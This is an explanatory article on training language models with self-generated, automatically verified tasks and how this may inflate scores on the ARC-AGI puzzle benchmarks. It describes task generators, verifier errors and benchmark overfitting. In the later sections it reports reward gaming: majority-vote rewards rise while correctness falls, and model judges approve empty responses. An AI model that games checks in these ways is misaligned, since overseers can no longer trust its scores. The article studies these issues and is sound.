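# Training on generated and automatically checked tasks, and its effect on benchmarks of unseen tasks

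## The loop, the benchmark it was described for, and the claim

A language model can produce part of its own training material. It writes new problems and attempts them, and a program checks its answers. The developer then trains the model on the reasoning behind the correct answers and repeats the process. The method suits domains where a program can check answers, such as mathematics, programming and some puzzles. It also affects how researchers measure AI. They compare systems on sets of test problems called benchmarks, and because a benchmark usually has a recognisable format, a model can practise on imitations of it.

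In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that maintains the ARC-AGI series of puzzle benchmarks, said it believed that practice of this general kind had already undermined two of its own tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. The argument appears in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third benchmark in the series. It concerns large reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The Foundation describes a simple strategy that a developer could follow:

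1. Ask a model to generate more tasks from the domain.
2. Have the model solve them.
3. Check the solutions with a reliable verifier.
4. Train on the reasoning that the model produced, and go back to step 1.

A verifier is any procedure that decides whether an answer is correct, such as a comparison with a known answer, a software test suite or a proof checker. A trace is the written reasoning, program or sequence of actions that a model produced on the way to an answer. Step 4 uses traces because they record how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The Foundation believes that today's models still depend on training on particular kinds of task, but that they now learn task-specific chains of reasoning, whereas older models learned the task data.

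According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this verifier-based loop can grow to millions of tasks. That would be enough to cover the domain densely during training, "considerably reducing or outright removing the need for test-time adaptation". Here, the task space is the set of all tasks that a benchmark's format and design rules allow, along with the probability of drawing each one. Coverage density is how much of that space is close enough to a training task that the model can solve it without adapting. What "adapting" means depends on what an ARC task requires of a solver.

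### What an ARC task looks like

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, published the first version of the benchmark in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. Each task has a hidden rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The solver sees a few demonstration pairs, each an input grid and its output grid, and must work out the output for one or more test grids. The invented task below is much smaller than most real ones. Its digits stand for colours, and 0 is the empty background.

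```
  Pair 1               Pair 2               Test

0 3 0    0 3 0       0 0 0    0 0 0       8 0 0    ? ? ?
0 0 0 -> 0 3 0       0 0 6 -> 0 0 6       0 0 4 -> ? ? ?
0 0 0    0 3 0       0 0 0    0 0 6       0 0 0    ? ? ?
```

The first pair fits at least two rules, "fill the whole column of the coloured cell" and "draw a line from the coloured cell down to the bottom edge". The second pair excludes the first rule, because the cell above the 6 stays empty. So the answer has 8 0 0 in its top row and 8 0 4 in both rows below. The demonstrations had one coloured cell each, but the test grid has two, so the solver has to extend the rule to two without help. Changing the colours, the positions and the size of the grid can turn one rule into a great many tasks.

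Real grids range from 1×1 to 30×30 cells and use up to ten colours. A task typically has two to five demonstration pairs, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). The tasks require no language or facts about the world. They draw on what psychologists call core knowledge, which small children already have: that objects persist and can be counted, and that shapes can be symmetrical or enclose a space.

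Scoring is by exact match, so the solver must get the output grid's height, width and every cell right. A 30×30 answer with 899 of its 900 cells correct scores zero. The solver gets two attempts at each test input and must get all of a task's test inputs right to solve it. Random guessing is very unlikely to work, because even if the solver knows that the output is 3×3, there are a billion ways to fill it with ten colours.

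ARC-AGI-2, which the Foundation released in March 2025, keeps this format but makes the rules harder. Many tasks in the first version use a single transformation, such as "objects fall down". In the second version, several rules often apply at once and interact, or each step depends on the result of the one before. Some tasks define their own symbols. In one, coloured rectangles with holes act as a key, and a shape elsewhere in the grid takes the colour of the rectangle with the same number of holes. Because rules can be combined, there are far more possible tasks than basic transformations.

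### Public and hidden sets

Each version of the benchmark has public tasks that anyone may study and hidden tasks that determine the official scores. The counts below come from the ARC Prize Foundation's dataset pages, *ARC-AGI-1* and *ARC-AGI-2*.

| Set | Who has access | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | Everyone | 400 | 1,000 |
| Public evaluation | Everyone | 400 | 120 |
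| Semi-private | The Foundation, which sends the tasks to commercial models for scoring | 100 | 120 |
| Private | The Foundation, which runs competition entries on the tasks offline | 100 | 120 |

The Foundation's publications differ on the size of the ARC-AGI-2 training set. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes it as 400 tasks imported from ARC-AGI-1, while the ARC-AGI-2 paper gives no figure. The official data repository, ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, lists 1,000 training tasks, some from ARC-AGI-1 and some new. The repository's figure is the better one to use because the repository holds the data itself.

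The semi-private set exists because a company's model normally runs on the company's own computers. To test it, the Foundation has to send the tasks to those computers, which creates a small risk that the tasks end up in training data. The private set avoids that risk because competitors submit their code, which then runs without an internet connection.

The similarity between the public and hidden tasks matters a good deal for the claim. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation wanted scores on the three evaluation sets to be comparable, so it tried candidate tasks on about 400 members of the public and sorted them until average human accuracy differed by no more than one percentage point between sets. ARC Prize calls the resulting sets statistically similar. This is good test design, but it also gives anyone who wants to imitate the hidden tasks 120 public examples of about the right difficulty, in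 addition to the 1,000 training tasks. The match is not perfect, because Chollet and colleagues report in the ARC-AGI-2 paper that the designers preferred to put newly written tasks in the hidden sets and left already public ones in the public set.

### Why preparation was supposed to be impossible

The benchmark grew out of a definition. Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can "buy" as much skill as he likes with enough training data or enough built-in knowledge. He proposed to define intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, over some range of tasks, taking account of three things: its priors (what it knew at the start), its experience (how much it has practised) and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks (how far they lie from what it has met before). In the formal version, each task contributes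 a term whose core is the ratio

$$\frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

A system does well on this measure if it masters an unfamiliar task after three examples, but badly if it reaches the same score after training on a million similar tasks. That training counts against it because it is an enormous amount of experience and because it makes the test task much less unfamiliar.

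A benchmark score measures only skill, though. It can indicate efficiency only if the designers also limit priors and experience, which ARC's rules were meant to do. They limit the priors a solver needs to core knowledge, and the experience available within a task to a handful of demonstration pairs. Experience from outside the task was harder to limit, and here Chollet relied on novelty. People wrote every task by hand and gave each its own logic, so that remembering the solution to one would not reveal the solution to another. For ARC-AGI-2, reviewers compared the candidate tasks side by side and treated two as redundant if a single program would probably solve both. The tasks that decided the official score stayed hidden. The reasoning was that developers could not practise for the test if they could neither see it nor find its rules elsewhere.

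For some years the results agreed with the theory. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that no entry based on deep learning scored above 1% in the first public competition, in 2020. It also reports that, as of the end of 2024, no system that predicted output grids directly with frozen weights had passed 11%. Fine-tuning a strong language model on millions of synthetic ARC examples produced a score of about 10%, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide*.

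The scores began to rise when entrants let their systems do substantial work on each task after training ended. This is called test-time adaptation, and it has three main forms.

Test-time training updates the model's weights on a task's demonstration pairs, usually after adding copies of those pairs altered by rotations, colour swaps and similar changes. Each task therefore gets a slightly different model. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek et al., 2024) traces the idea to work on "local learning" in the early 1990s.

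Search tries many candidate solutions without changing the model's weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an early entrant in the 2024 competition, had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per task and used the demonstration pairs to select the promising ones.

Long reasoning also doesn't change the model's weights. The model writes out hypotheses, tests them against the task's example pairs and corrects itself before it answers. Chollet and colleagues class this as a kind of search, but it should be distinguished from other kinds because the model does it in a single stretch of text and outsiders can see little of it beyond its length. Length is a crude guide to how much adaptation a task needs. Chollet and colleagues found that, on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (short chunks of text) of reasoning and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

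With these methods, the best score on the private ARC-AGI-1 set rose from 33% to 55.5% in 2024. At the end of that year, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76% on the semi-private set at an estimated $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 took longer to rise. The winning entry of 2025 scored 24% on its private set. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% in the results of 4 December 2026, with a top score of 91.25%.

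The systems that used adaptation also trained on more and more ARC-like data, so their success may not be due to adaptation alone. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes competitive solvers as pipelines that combine synthetic data, model adaptation, search and ensembles. The 2025 winner, a team from NVIDIA, relied on both synthetic tasks and test-time training. A final score does not separate what such a system worked out during the test from what it had practised beforehand.

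### The claim and its parts

In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) wrote that even a well-made benchmark could now be "overfit" if its public and private tasks were too similar and a model had trained on a lot of public data from the domain. It believed this was happening to both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not tell whether developers were doing it on purpose. The competition report of January 2026 repeated the claim and acknowledged that the size of the effect was unknown. These earlier accounts described exposure to existing public data, and *ARC-AGI-3* added the loop, which lets developers generate as much new data as they want.

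A developer needs only the public tasks and a good sense of what else the format allows to run the loop, so it works without any leaked information about the hidden tasks. Leaks were an earlier concern because four competitions used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The Foundation estimates that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those tasks, each of which gave a small hint about their content.

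The Foundation observes that reasoning models have some real ability to adapt, rather than merely memorising, and can therefore handle tasks less similar to their training data than older models could. If each training task prepares a model for a wider range of similar tasks, fewer training tasks are needed to cover the possible tasks. But the paper does not define how similar a new task must be to a training task for the model to handle it, and it reports no experiment in which someone ran the loop and measured the result.

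The claim contains four propositions, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

1. The loop can run at scale. A model can write millions of sensible tasks and solve a useful share of them, the verifier can remove the wrong answers, and repeated rounds of training continue to help.

2. The loop can reach dense coverage. A million tasks might still be variations on a few hundred rules. The generated tasks have to spread over the task space, including the interacting rules that make ARC-AGI-2 hard.

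3. Coverage can replace adaptation. After enough of this training, a model solves new tasks from the same space with much less weight updating, search or long reasoning, or with none. "Considerably reducing" the need is a far weaker statement than "outright removing" it, and an experiment could support one without the other.

4. This has happened to ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. Here the question is a historical one, about how companies trained particular models. The Foundation's published evidence is an inference from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, which used ARC's usual number-to-colour code although the prompt had not supplied it. Ordinary exposure to public ARC data could have had some of the same effect on scores without anyone running the loop, so evidence of familiarity with ARC and evidence of the loop are separate matters.

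## Generating tasks

The first step of the loop requires new tasks, each with a rule, input grids on which the rule has an effect, and demonstrations from which the rule can be inferred. If the rule is a computer program, correct answers take almost no work to produce, because running the program on an input grid gives the output grid.

The answers are exact even if the program contains a mistake. If a programmer describes a rule as "draw a line down" but writes code that draws the line up, every pair will still follow one rule, and only the description will be wrong. Some generators make the answer before the question. In *ARC-GEN*, Moffitt (2025) found that it was usually easier to write a program that makes a task than one that solves it, because the program that makes the task can draw the finished output and then hide parts of it to create the input.

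### New instances of known rules

Hodel (2024), in *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation*, worked out the rule behind each of the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and wrote a program for each that generates new input-output pairs. A typical program in this collection, called RE-ARC, is 40 lines long and randomly picks whatever the rule leaves open, such as the size of the grid or the number and shape of the objects. In one original task, for instance, the input always shows three pink rectangles on a 15×15 grid, and the output adds a green border around each rectangle and fills any holes with yellow. RE-ARC's version also varies the number of rectangles, their colours and the size of the grid.

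To catch errors, Hodel also wrote a solver for each task and kept a generated pair only if the solver gave the same output. For the median task, this yields about 1,000 distinct, checked pairs per second. Every generator can make at least 10,000 pairs, and most could make far more. Together they can make at least four million, but all of these pairs follow the same 400 rules.

Two programmers can interpret the same rule differently. Another group had written solutions for some of these tasks, and when Moffitt ran them on RE-ARC's examples, they gave the right output only 3.7% of the time. That group had covered 27% of the tasks, which probably accounts for part of the failure. Moffitt also attributes it to RE-ARC's wider range of inputs, because a program can be right on every grid in the original task and wrong on a larger or more crowded one.

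RE-ARC draws one pair at a time, so a task assembled from its pairs may be unsolvable. For example, a rule might treat 3×3 objects one way and 5×5 objects another. If the demonstrations happen to contain only 3×3 objects and the test grid contains a 5×5 object, a solver can't infer how to treat it. *ARC-TGI* (Lehmann, Khushbakht and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each generator three functions. The first draws an input grid, the second applies the rule, and the third assembles the complete task and redraws it until the demonstrations contain everything the test requires.

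Their release has 461 generators: 215 for tasks from ARC-AGI-1, 66 for ARC-AGI-2 and 180 for a simplified version of ARC with 5×5 grids. Some generators vary the rule slightly, so each of these covers a small group of closely related rules. In one original task, coloured bars move to the bottom of the grid and line up on the right. Its generator also makes tasks in which the bars stack at the top or line up on the left, and uses the same directions throughout a task so that the solver can infer them.

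This approach is slow. Lehmann and colleagues spent 14 months inspecting samples from the generators and correcting the code. Language models helped draft the code. They produced a working version at the first attempt in 40% of cases, and in 65% after several rounds of prompting. People wrote part of the code for the rest.

With the generators, researchers can vary the number of rules separately from the number of tasks per rule. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, trained small models on tasks from between 60 and 193 generators and always tested them on new tasks from the same 50 generators. The best model's accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.6% as the number of training generators grew. Each generator contributed 50 examples, so the amount of training data grew too, and the extra rules may not account for all of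 the improvement. When the researchers kept the rules fixed and added examples of each, the model improved on some rules but levelled off or got worse on others. Its accuracy on original ARC tasks never exceeded 3.5%.

### New rules written by a language model

A person can write only a limited number of generators, so Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, used a language model to write most of theirs. They began with 100 "seeds" for their system, BARC. A seed is a handwritten file for one ARC training task that contains a description of the rule in English, a function that applies the rule, and a function that generates random input grids suited to the rule. In one seed, the input shows two maroon patterns with a blue bar between them, and the output shows in teal the cells that are empty in both patterns.

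BARC makes a new task in three steps.

1. A language model reads the descriptions from a random selection of seeds and writes new ones in a similar style. One result combined colour blending with shapes that expand outwards.
2. The system finds the four seeds whose descriptions are most similar to the new one. It shows them to a model, together with a library of useful functions, and the model writes the two functions for the new task.
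3. The system runs the code. The input function draws grids and the rule function turns them into outputs.

The input function matters as much as the rule. A grid that suits a maze task is useless for a symmetry task. Li and colleagues judged that a language model could not write out complex, exact grids by itself, but a program can generate as many as needed.

Automatic filters then discard bad tasks. The code must run, produce at least four pairs, give the same output each time for the same input, and keep the grids within 30×30 cells. In at least one pair, the output must differ from the input. Another filter swaps the colours in the input and checks that the output changes in the same way, which excludes rules that do arithmetic with the digits that stand for colours.

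The researchers made sets of 100,000 tasks from 100 seeds. They then looked for training tasks that their models still failed, wrote 60 more seeds for those, and made 200,000 tasks from the 160 seeds. Their largest collection has 400,000 tasks and includes 100,000 examples from RE-ARC.

BARC comes closer than RE-ARC to the first step of the ARC Prize Foundation's loop, because a model invents the rules. However, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini wrote the tasks, while a different model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, trained on them. When the stronger model, GPT-4, wrote the descriptions in place of GPT-4o mini, the trained system's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 26.5%.

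The filters do not test whether two generated programs carry out the same rule, or whether the pairs in a task fit only one rule. It is therefore unclear how many different rules the 400,000 tasks contain.

### Systematic search through a rule language

Nguyen and Trinh (2026), in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, built a collection of 12,000 rules around those two tests. They designed a small programming language for grid transformations and had an ordinary search program pick rules from it, without using a language model to write or select them. Because the language is typed, each step accepts and returns a particular kind of thing, such as an object or a whole grid, and only steps that fit together can form a program.

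In the first version of the language, a rule selects an object, transforms its shape and draws the result. There are 25 ways to measure objects, and the rule can select the one with the highest or the lowest value. There are 48 transformations, 27 ways of drawing the result, and two definitions of an object, depending on whether cells that touch only diagonally belong together. The number of possible programs is

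$$(25 \times 2) \times 48 \times 27 \times 2 = 129{,}600$$

This version supplied 2,000 of the 12,000 rules. The other 10,000 came from a second version with seven families of rules. One family adds more steps to the select-transform-draw sequence and allows 88.4 million programs by itself. Rules in other families combine two objects, repair a damaged symmetry, trace paths around walls, or count features and pack the results into a row.

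#### A rule and its behaviour

One finished rule belongs to a family that compares two framed panels. The program flips both panels top to bottom, aligns their lower-right corners and marks the cells that are occupied in both. The invented example below is smaller and leaves out the frames and colours.

```
Panel A    Panel B       A flipped    B flipped       Output

X X .      X .           X . X        X X             . . .
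. X X      X X           . X X        X .             . X X
X . X                    X X .                        . X .
```

The flipped panel B covers the lower-right four cells of the flipped panel A. Three of those cells are occupied in both panels, so the output has three marks.

Before such a program can enter the collection, it has to do something that no earlier rule does. Comparing the code cannot establish this. A program that flips a grid twice is longer than one that leaves it alone, but they give the same result. Nguyen and Trinh compared behaviour instead. They prepared a fixed bank of test inputs, or probes, and recorded what each program did with them. The record for a program $p$ is its behaviour signature:

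$$v(p) = \big(p(x_1),\, p(x_2),\, \dots,\, p(x_n)\big)$$

Each entry is an output grid or, if the program failed on that probe, the type of error. The full signature has 572 slots: 220 for general grids, 96 for pairs of panels and 256 for damaged symmetrical patterns. A program runs only on the probes that suit its family, so the panel rule fills 96 slots and a fixed marker fills the rest.

The search program also looked for rules that differ only by a rotation or reflection. For example, a variant of the panel rule that aligns the upper-right corners gives the same result as turning the input upside down, applying the original rule and turning the output back. A grid has eight such symmetries, counting the one that does nothing. For each symmetry $g$, the program computed the signature of the rule "apply $g$, then $p$, then undo $g$". It kept whichever of the eight signatures came first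 in a fixed order, so that all versions of a rule ended up with the same signature.

A candidate passed if it ran successfully on at least 16 probes and its ordinary and symmetry-adjusted signatures each differed from those of every admitted rule in at least three slots. The search program tried 89,600 candidates for the second version of the language.

| Outcome | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
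| Admitted | 37,102 | 41.4% |
| Same behaviour as another rule after a rotation or reflection | 29,423 | 32.8% |
| Ran on fewer than 16 probes | 16,957 | 18.9% |
| Same behaviour as another rule without any adjustment | 5,705 | 6.4% |
| Differed from another rule in fewer than three slots | 413 | 0.5% |

All 89,600 candidates had different code, but nearly half of those that did not fail on too many probes behaved exactly or almost exactly like a rule already in the collection. Counting each generated program as a separate rule could therefore overstate the number of rules by a similar factor, or a larger one if the author is less systematic. Rotated versions may still be useful for training, but they add little to the range of ideas.

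A new signature does not always mean a new function. Two rules can agree on every grid that both can process and still have different signatures because they fail in different ways. Rules that run on different parts of the probe bank always count as different. Nguyen and Trinh therefore claim 12,000 distinct signatures, not 12,000 distinct functions.

#### Examples that single out the rule

To turn the rule into a task, a scene generator for the panel family produces candidate input grids, and the rule's program computes the outputs. The task needs five demonstration pairs and one test pair. Each input has a strip of ten cells along one edge that shows which colour has which role, such as background, object or result. The colours change from pair to pair.

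Random pairs may not be enough to identify the rule. If both panels were the same size in every demonstration, a solver could not tell which corners to align, because every choice would give the same output. If every shape looked the same upside down, a solver could not detect the flip.

A task with this defect harms training. Without its second demonstration, the earlier example with the coloured cells and vertical lines would fit two rules that give different answers to the test. The verifier would accept one answer and reject the other, although the solver had no grounds for choosing between them. Training on the accepted answer would then reward a lucky guess and discard equally good reasoning.

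Nguyen and Trinh tested each task against rival rules, which included up to eight admitted rules with similar signatures and every program that differed from the true rule in a single element. For example, a panel rule without the flip differs in one element. On the miniature above, it would mark two cells on a diagonal instead of the correct three.

Every rival rule had to give the wrong output on at least two of the six pairs. The solver cannot see the test pair's answer, so this requirement ensured that at least one demonstration ruled out the rival, whichever pair served as the test. Each step of the true rule also had to affect the output in at least two pairs.

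This guarantee covers only the rival rules on the list. The search program found them with a fast approximate method, and a person might think of a rule that the language cannot express. Still, this check is much stronger than running the code and looking for errors.

#### Shortcut solvers

A task can identify its rule and still have an easy way around it. Twelve simple programs tried to answer each test from the five demonstrations, and the task failed if any of them succeeded. Their methods were:

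- returning the input unchanged, giving one constant output, or copying the output of a demonstration
- cropping the input to its non-background part, or taking a fixed block, a row or a column from it
- scaling or tiling the input
- swapping two colours, or recolouring the grid after a rotation or reflection
- looking up the answer in a table of shapes or a table of colours

These programs had solved 15.7% of the tasks from an earlier generator by the same researchers. A model trained on those tasks could have answered correctly without learning the intended rules.

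The search program tried to make tasks for 18,635 of the admitted rules and stopped once it had a surplus in each family. It succeeded for 13,166, or 71%. It made a valid task for all 1,538 panel rules it tried, but for only 46% of the rules in the largest family. After removing some remaining aliases and limiting each family to a quota, Nguyen and Trinh released 10,000 rules, in addition to the 2,000 earlier ones. They then generated up to seven more tasks per rule, for a total of 95,993 tasks.

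Building the 12,000 rules took 56 hours on 14 CPU workers, without GPUs. A separate audit of the rules and their first tasks found no match with any of 19,721 existing tasks, including those published by the ARC Prize Foundation, even after allowing for rotations, reflections and changes of colour.

### Limits on variety and realism

All three methods start from human ideas about what a rule can be. RE-ARC starts from its 400 tasks, and BARC starts from its seeds and function library. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their system draws on knowledge people put into the seeds and does not discover such knowledge itself. When they found gaps, they filled them by hand.

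It is less clear how much the seeds limit the results. Li and colleagues made 40,000 tasks from different numbers of seeds, up to 100, and found that accuracy soon stopped improving as they added more. They suspect that each seed contributes a few core concepts and that a modest number of seeds covers nearly all the important ones. This is encouraging for the loop, but they measured accuracy on ARC-AGI-1. Seeds that contain all the basic concepts might still produce few of the combinations that make ARC-AGI-2 hard.

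The rule language has firmer limits, despite its millions of programs. Its steps run in a fixed order, without the conditions that many ARC-AGI-2 tasks include, such as "if the object touches the border, do this instead". No output can be larger than its input. The solver must read the strip of colours as a key, as in some ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but the strip always has the same format and the same six roles. A model therefore only has to learn how to read it once, whereas each ARC-AGI-2 task with a key uses a new one.

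A language model can generate a wider range of tasks than a fixed grammar, but it tends to repeat the same ideas. *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation* describes a simple demonstration of this repetition.

In a 2026 paper, researchers asked a model for five exam questions, cleared the conversation and repeated the request 200 times. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates of questions from the first 50 batches. The researchers solved this problem by keeping a record of earlier questions, rejecting close matches and steering each batch towards new topics.

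Using several models may add little variety, because different models tend to repeat the same answers. In *CreativityNeuro* (2026), six models took a word-association test of divergent thinking. On average, a model's ten most frequent words made up a quarter of its output, and "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the most frequent words in all three model families. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) cites several studies in which models trained on another model's output inherited its lack of variety and made it worse. None of these experiments used ARC tasks. BARC selects seeds at random, which gives the model a different starting point each time and should reduce repetition, but nobody has measured by how much.

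Automatically generated grids also look different from those people draw. Hodel notes that RE-ARC's examples vary more than the originals and can be much easier or much harder. He does not guarantee that a person could solve them all. Nguyen and Trinh measured the differences for their own tasks.

| | Nguyen and Trinh's tasks | ARC-AGI-2 public training | ARC-AGI-2 public evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
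| Cells in the median input grid | 750 | 100 | 361 |
| Average number of colours per input | 6.0 | 3.9 | 5.5 |
| Outputs with the same height and width as the input | 10.2% | 65.9% | 69.8% |
| Outputs larger than the input | 0% | 8.6% | 3.4% |
| Tasks whose inputs all share the same most common colour | 0% | 74.5% | 46.7% |

Some of these differences come from the quality checks. The shortcut solvers reject any task that simple cropping can solve, so only 0.1% of the generated outputs that are smaller than their inputs are an exact block of the input. The figure is 23.7% in the ARC-AGI-2 training set and 0.8% in the public evaluation set, so people evidently consider cropping a reasonable thing to ask for, at least in easier tasks.

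The checks did not measure difficulty either. When Nguyen and Trinh gave 28 test inputs from the collection to a reasoning model they had trained for ARC, it solved none of them and reached its 32,000-token limit every time. Such tasks add nothing to the loop, because the model produces no correct trace to train on. None of the models trained on the synthetic tasks did better on real tasks than the best model trained without them. Nguyen and Trinh suggest that the unusual grids may be partly responsible, but they did not test this.

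## Checking answers, and what a faulty checker does

After a model attempts the generated tasks, the verifier determines which traces go into the training data. It can accept a wrong answer (a false accept) or reject a right one (a false reject). Models also sometimes reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and because most verifiers check only the answer, that reasoning enters the training data too.

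### Kinds of verifier

The table lists the main kinds of verifier, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Verifier | What it checks | What it can wrongly accept | What it can wrongly reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | A valid proof of a badly translated problem | A sound argument, if the translation made the statement false |
| Exact match with an answer known by construction | Whether two answers are identical | A lucky guess | The same answer in another form |
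| Test suite | Whether a program gives the right results on chosen inputs | A program that fails on other inputs | A correct program, if a test is wrong |
| End-state check | Whether files and settings end up as the task requires | A result with a fault that the check does not cover | A valid result that the check's author did not foresee |
| Majority vote | Whether an answer agrees with the model's most frequent one | A mistake that the model makes often | A right answer that the model reaches rarely |
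| Model as judge | Whether a language model considers the answer right | A wrong answer that looks convincing | A right answer that looks unusual |

Proof checkers give mathematical certainty only about the formal statement, which can be a wrong translation of the original problem. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on 13 versions of five benchmarks for the proof checker Lean, about 10,000 problems. The checks produced 4,833 warnings and, in 398 cases, also a formal certificate of the fault. The versions overlap, so these counts are not error rates. One translation contained contradictory assumptions, which made any conclusion provable. Another problem had two variables swapped in its source, so the statement was false and could not be correctly proved. If a model writes its own formal problems, contradictory assumptions would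 give it easy successes that teach it nothing.

Exact match suits ARC unusually well. The rule's program has already produced the correct grid, and a grid can be written in only one way, so a correct answer won't fail because of its formatting. A wrong rule can still produce the correct grid by coincidence, and a reasonable answer can fail if the demonstrations fit several rules.

In mathematics, checkers often reject right answers, because a strict comparison rejects 0.5 when the reference answer is 1/2. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that when rule-based checkers accept a mathematical answer, it is right at least 99% of the time. But these checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of right answers in mathematics, and only 35% to 58% on general science questions.

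Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong programs. A suite runs a program on a limited number of inputs, so a program that fails only on other inputs still passes. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests of MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, accept 15.3% of the programs that a larger suite rejects.

A solver can check its rule for an ARC task by writing it as a program and running it on the task's few demonstrations, but a program that reproduces every demonstration may still get the test grid wrong. For example, filling the whole column fits the first demonstration of the earlier task with the vertical lines but gives the wrong test grid. Nguyen and Trinh collected 344 programs from a reasoning model on ARC-AGI-2's public evaluation tasks. Of these, 98 reproduced every demonstration, but only 76 of those also got the test grid right. During training, the developer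 can catch the other 22 because the test grid's answer is known, but in a real test the solver has only the demonstrations to check against.

For tasks such as editing a spreadsheet, an end-state check reads the resulting files and settings directly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that its checks agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, whereas a model judge working from screenshots agreed on 95.

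In majority voting, the model attempts a task many times and treats its most common answer as correct. This needs no outside information, but it also means that nothing corrects the majority when it is wrong. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the majority was wrong on 26% of the competition-style problems in MATH-500 and on 73% of those in AIME 2024, a harder set. Voting can still help for a while, because a wrong answer often differs from a wrong majority and so correctly gets no reward. In another study, only 37% of the majority answers were right at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were. Longer training tends to make the rewards less accurate. In one run, their accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising because the model was becoming more consistent but not more correct.

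Model judges mostly err by accepting wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges even approve responses with no content, such as a single punctuation mark. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, which limits the benefit of adding more of them. One study estimated that a panel of nine was worth about two independent votes.

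### Right answers from bad reasoning

An exact match on a large grid is unlikely to happen by luck, but it does not guarantee a sound trace. Nguyen and Trinh had a language-model agent read in full 1,144 accepted traces from two rounds of trace generation, and it rejected 16 (1.4%). Of these, seven contradicted themselves, five strayed from the task, three went back and forth without settling on anything, and one stated a rule without justifying it.

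The conditions favoured this low rate. Automatic filters had already removed traces that hit the token limit, repeated themselves or ended with phrases such as "best guess". Most of the traces also came from ARC-AGI-2's training tasks, which were fairly easy for the model (it solved 959 of their 1,076 test inputs). Nguyen and Trinh do not report any human check of the agent's judgement, or any comparison of models trained with and without the 16 traces.

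Bad reasoning was far more common when a model could see the answer. In another experiment, Nguyen and Trinh tried to get traces for 16 unsolved inputs by giving a model the correct output as a hint and telling it never to mention the hint. The model got eight right, and all eight traces mentioned the hint. An exact-match checker accepts such traces, although they show only how to justify an answer the model already has.

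### Why errors gather in the hardest tasks

In later rounds, Nguyen and Trinh also discarded right answers to small or rarely solved inputs as probably lucky guesses, unless the model had solved the input twice or had written a program that confirmed the answer. Rarely solved tasks need this extra care, as a short calculation shows.

Let $p$ be the solve rate, the share of a model's attempts at a task that are correct. Suppose that the verifier accepts every right answer and a share $f$ of the wrong ones. Out of $N$ attempts, it keeps $pN$ right answers and $f(1-p)N$ wrong ones. The share of bad traces in the kept set is therefore

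$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

For a verifier that accepts 5% of wrong answers, 1,000 attempts at a task give these results:

| Solve rate | Right answers kept | Wrong answers kept | Share of kept traces that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 800 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 25 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 45 | 31% |
| 0.01 | 10 | about 50 | 83% |

The verifier is equally accurate in every row, but on harder tasks more of the answers it checks are wrong, so wrong answers make up a larger share of the traces it keeps. Once the solve rate falls below $f/(1+f)$, which is just under 5% here, most of the kept traces are wrong.

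Developers often limit the number of traces per task so that easy tasks do not dominate the training data, but this also raises the share of wrong traces. Suppose a developer makes 1,000 attempts at each of two tasks, with solve rates of 0.8 and 0.1, and the verifier accepts every correct trace and 5% of wrong ones. If the developer keeps every accepted trace, 55 of 955 are wrong, or about 6%. If the developer keeps one accepted trace per task, chosen at random, the expected share of wrong traces is 16%.

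The formula also treats the verifier as equally reliable on all tasks, which may be too generous. Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that rejected 49% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. In the row for a solve rate of 0.1, rejecting half of the right answers would raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong from 31% to 47%. The share of wrong answers that the judge rejected also fell from 68% to 17% as the model that wrote them improved, so a verifier that works in the first round of the loop may not work in a later one.

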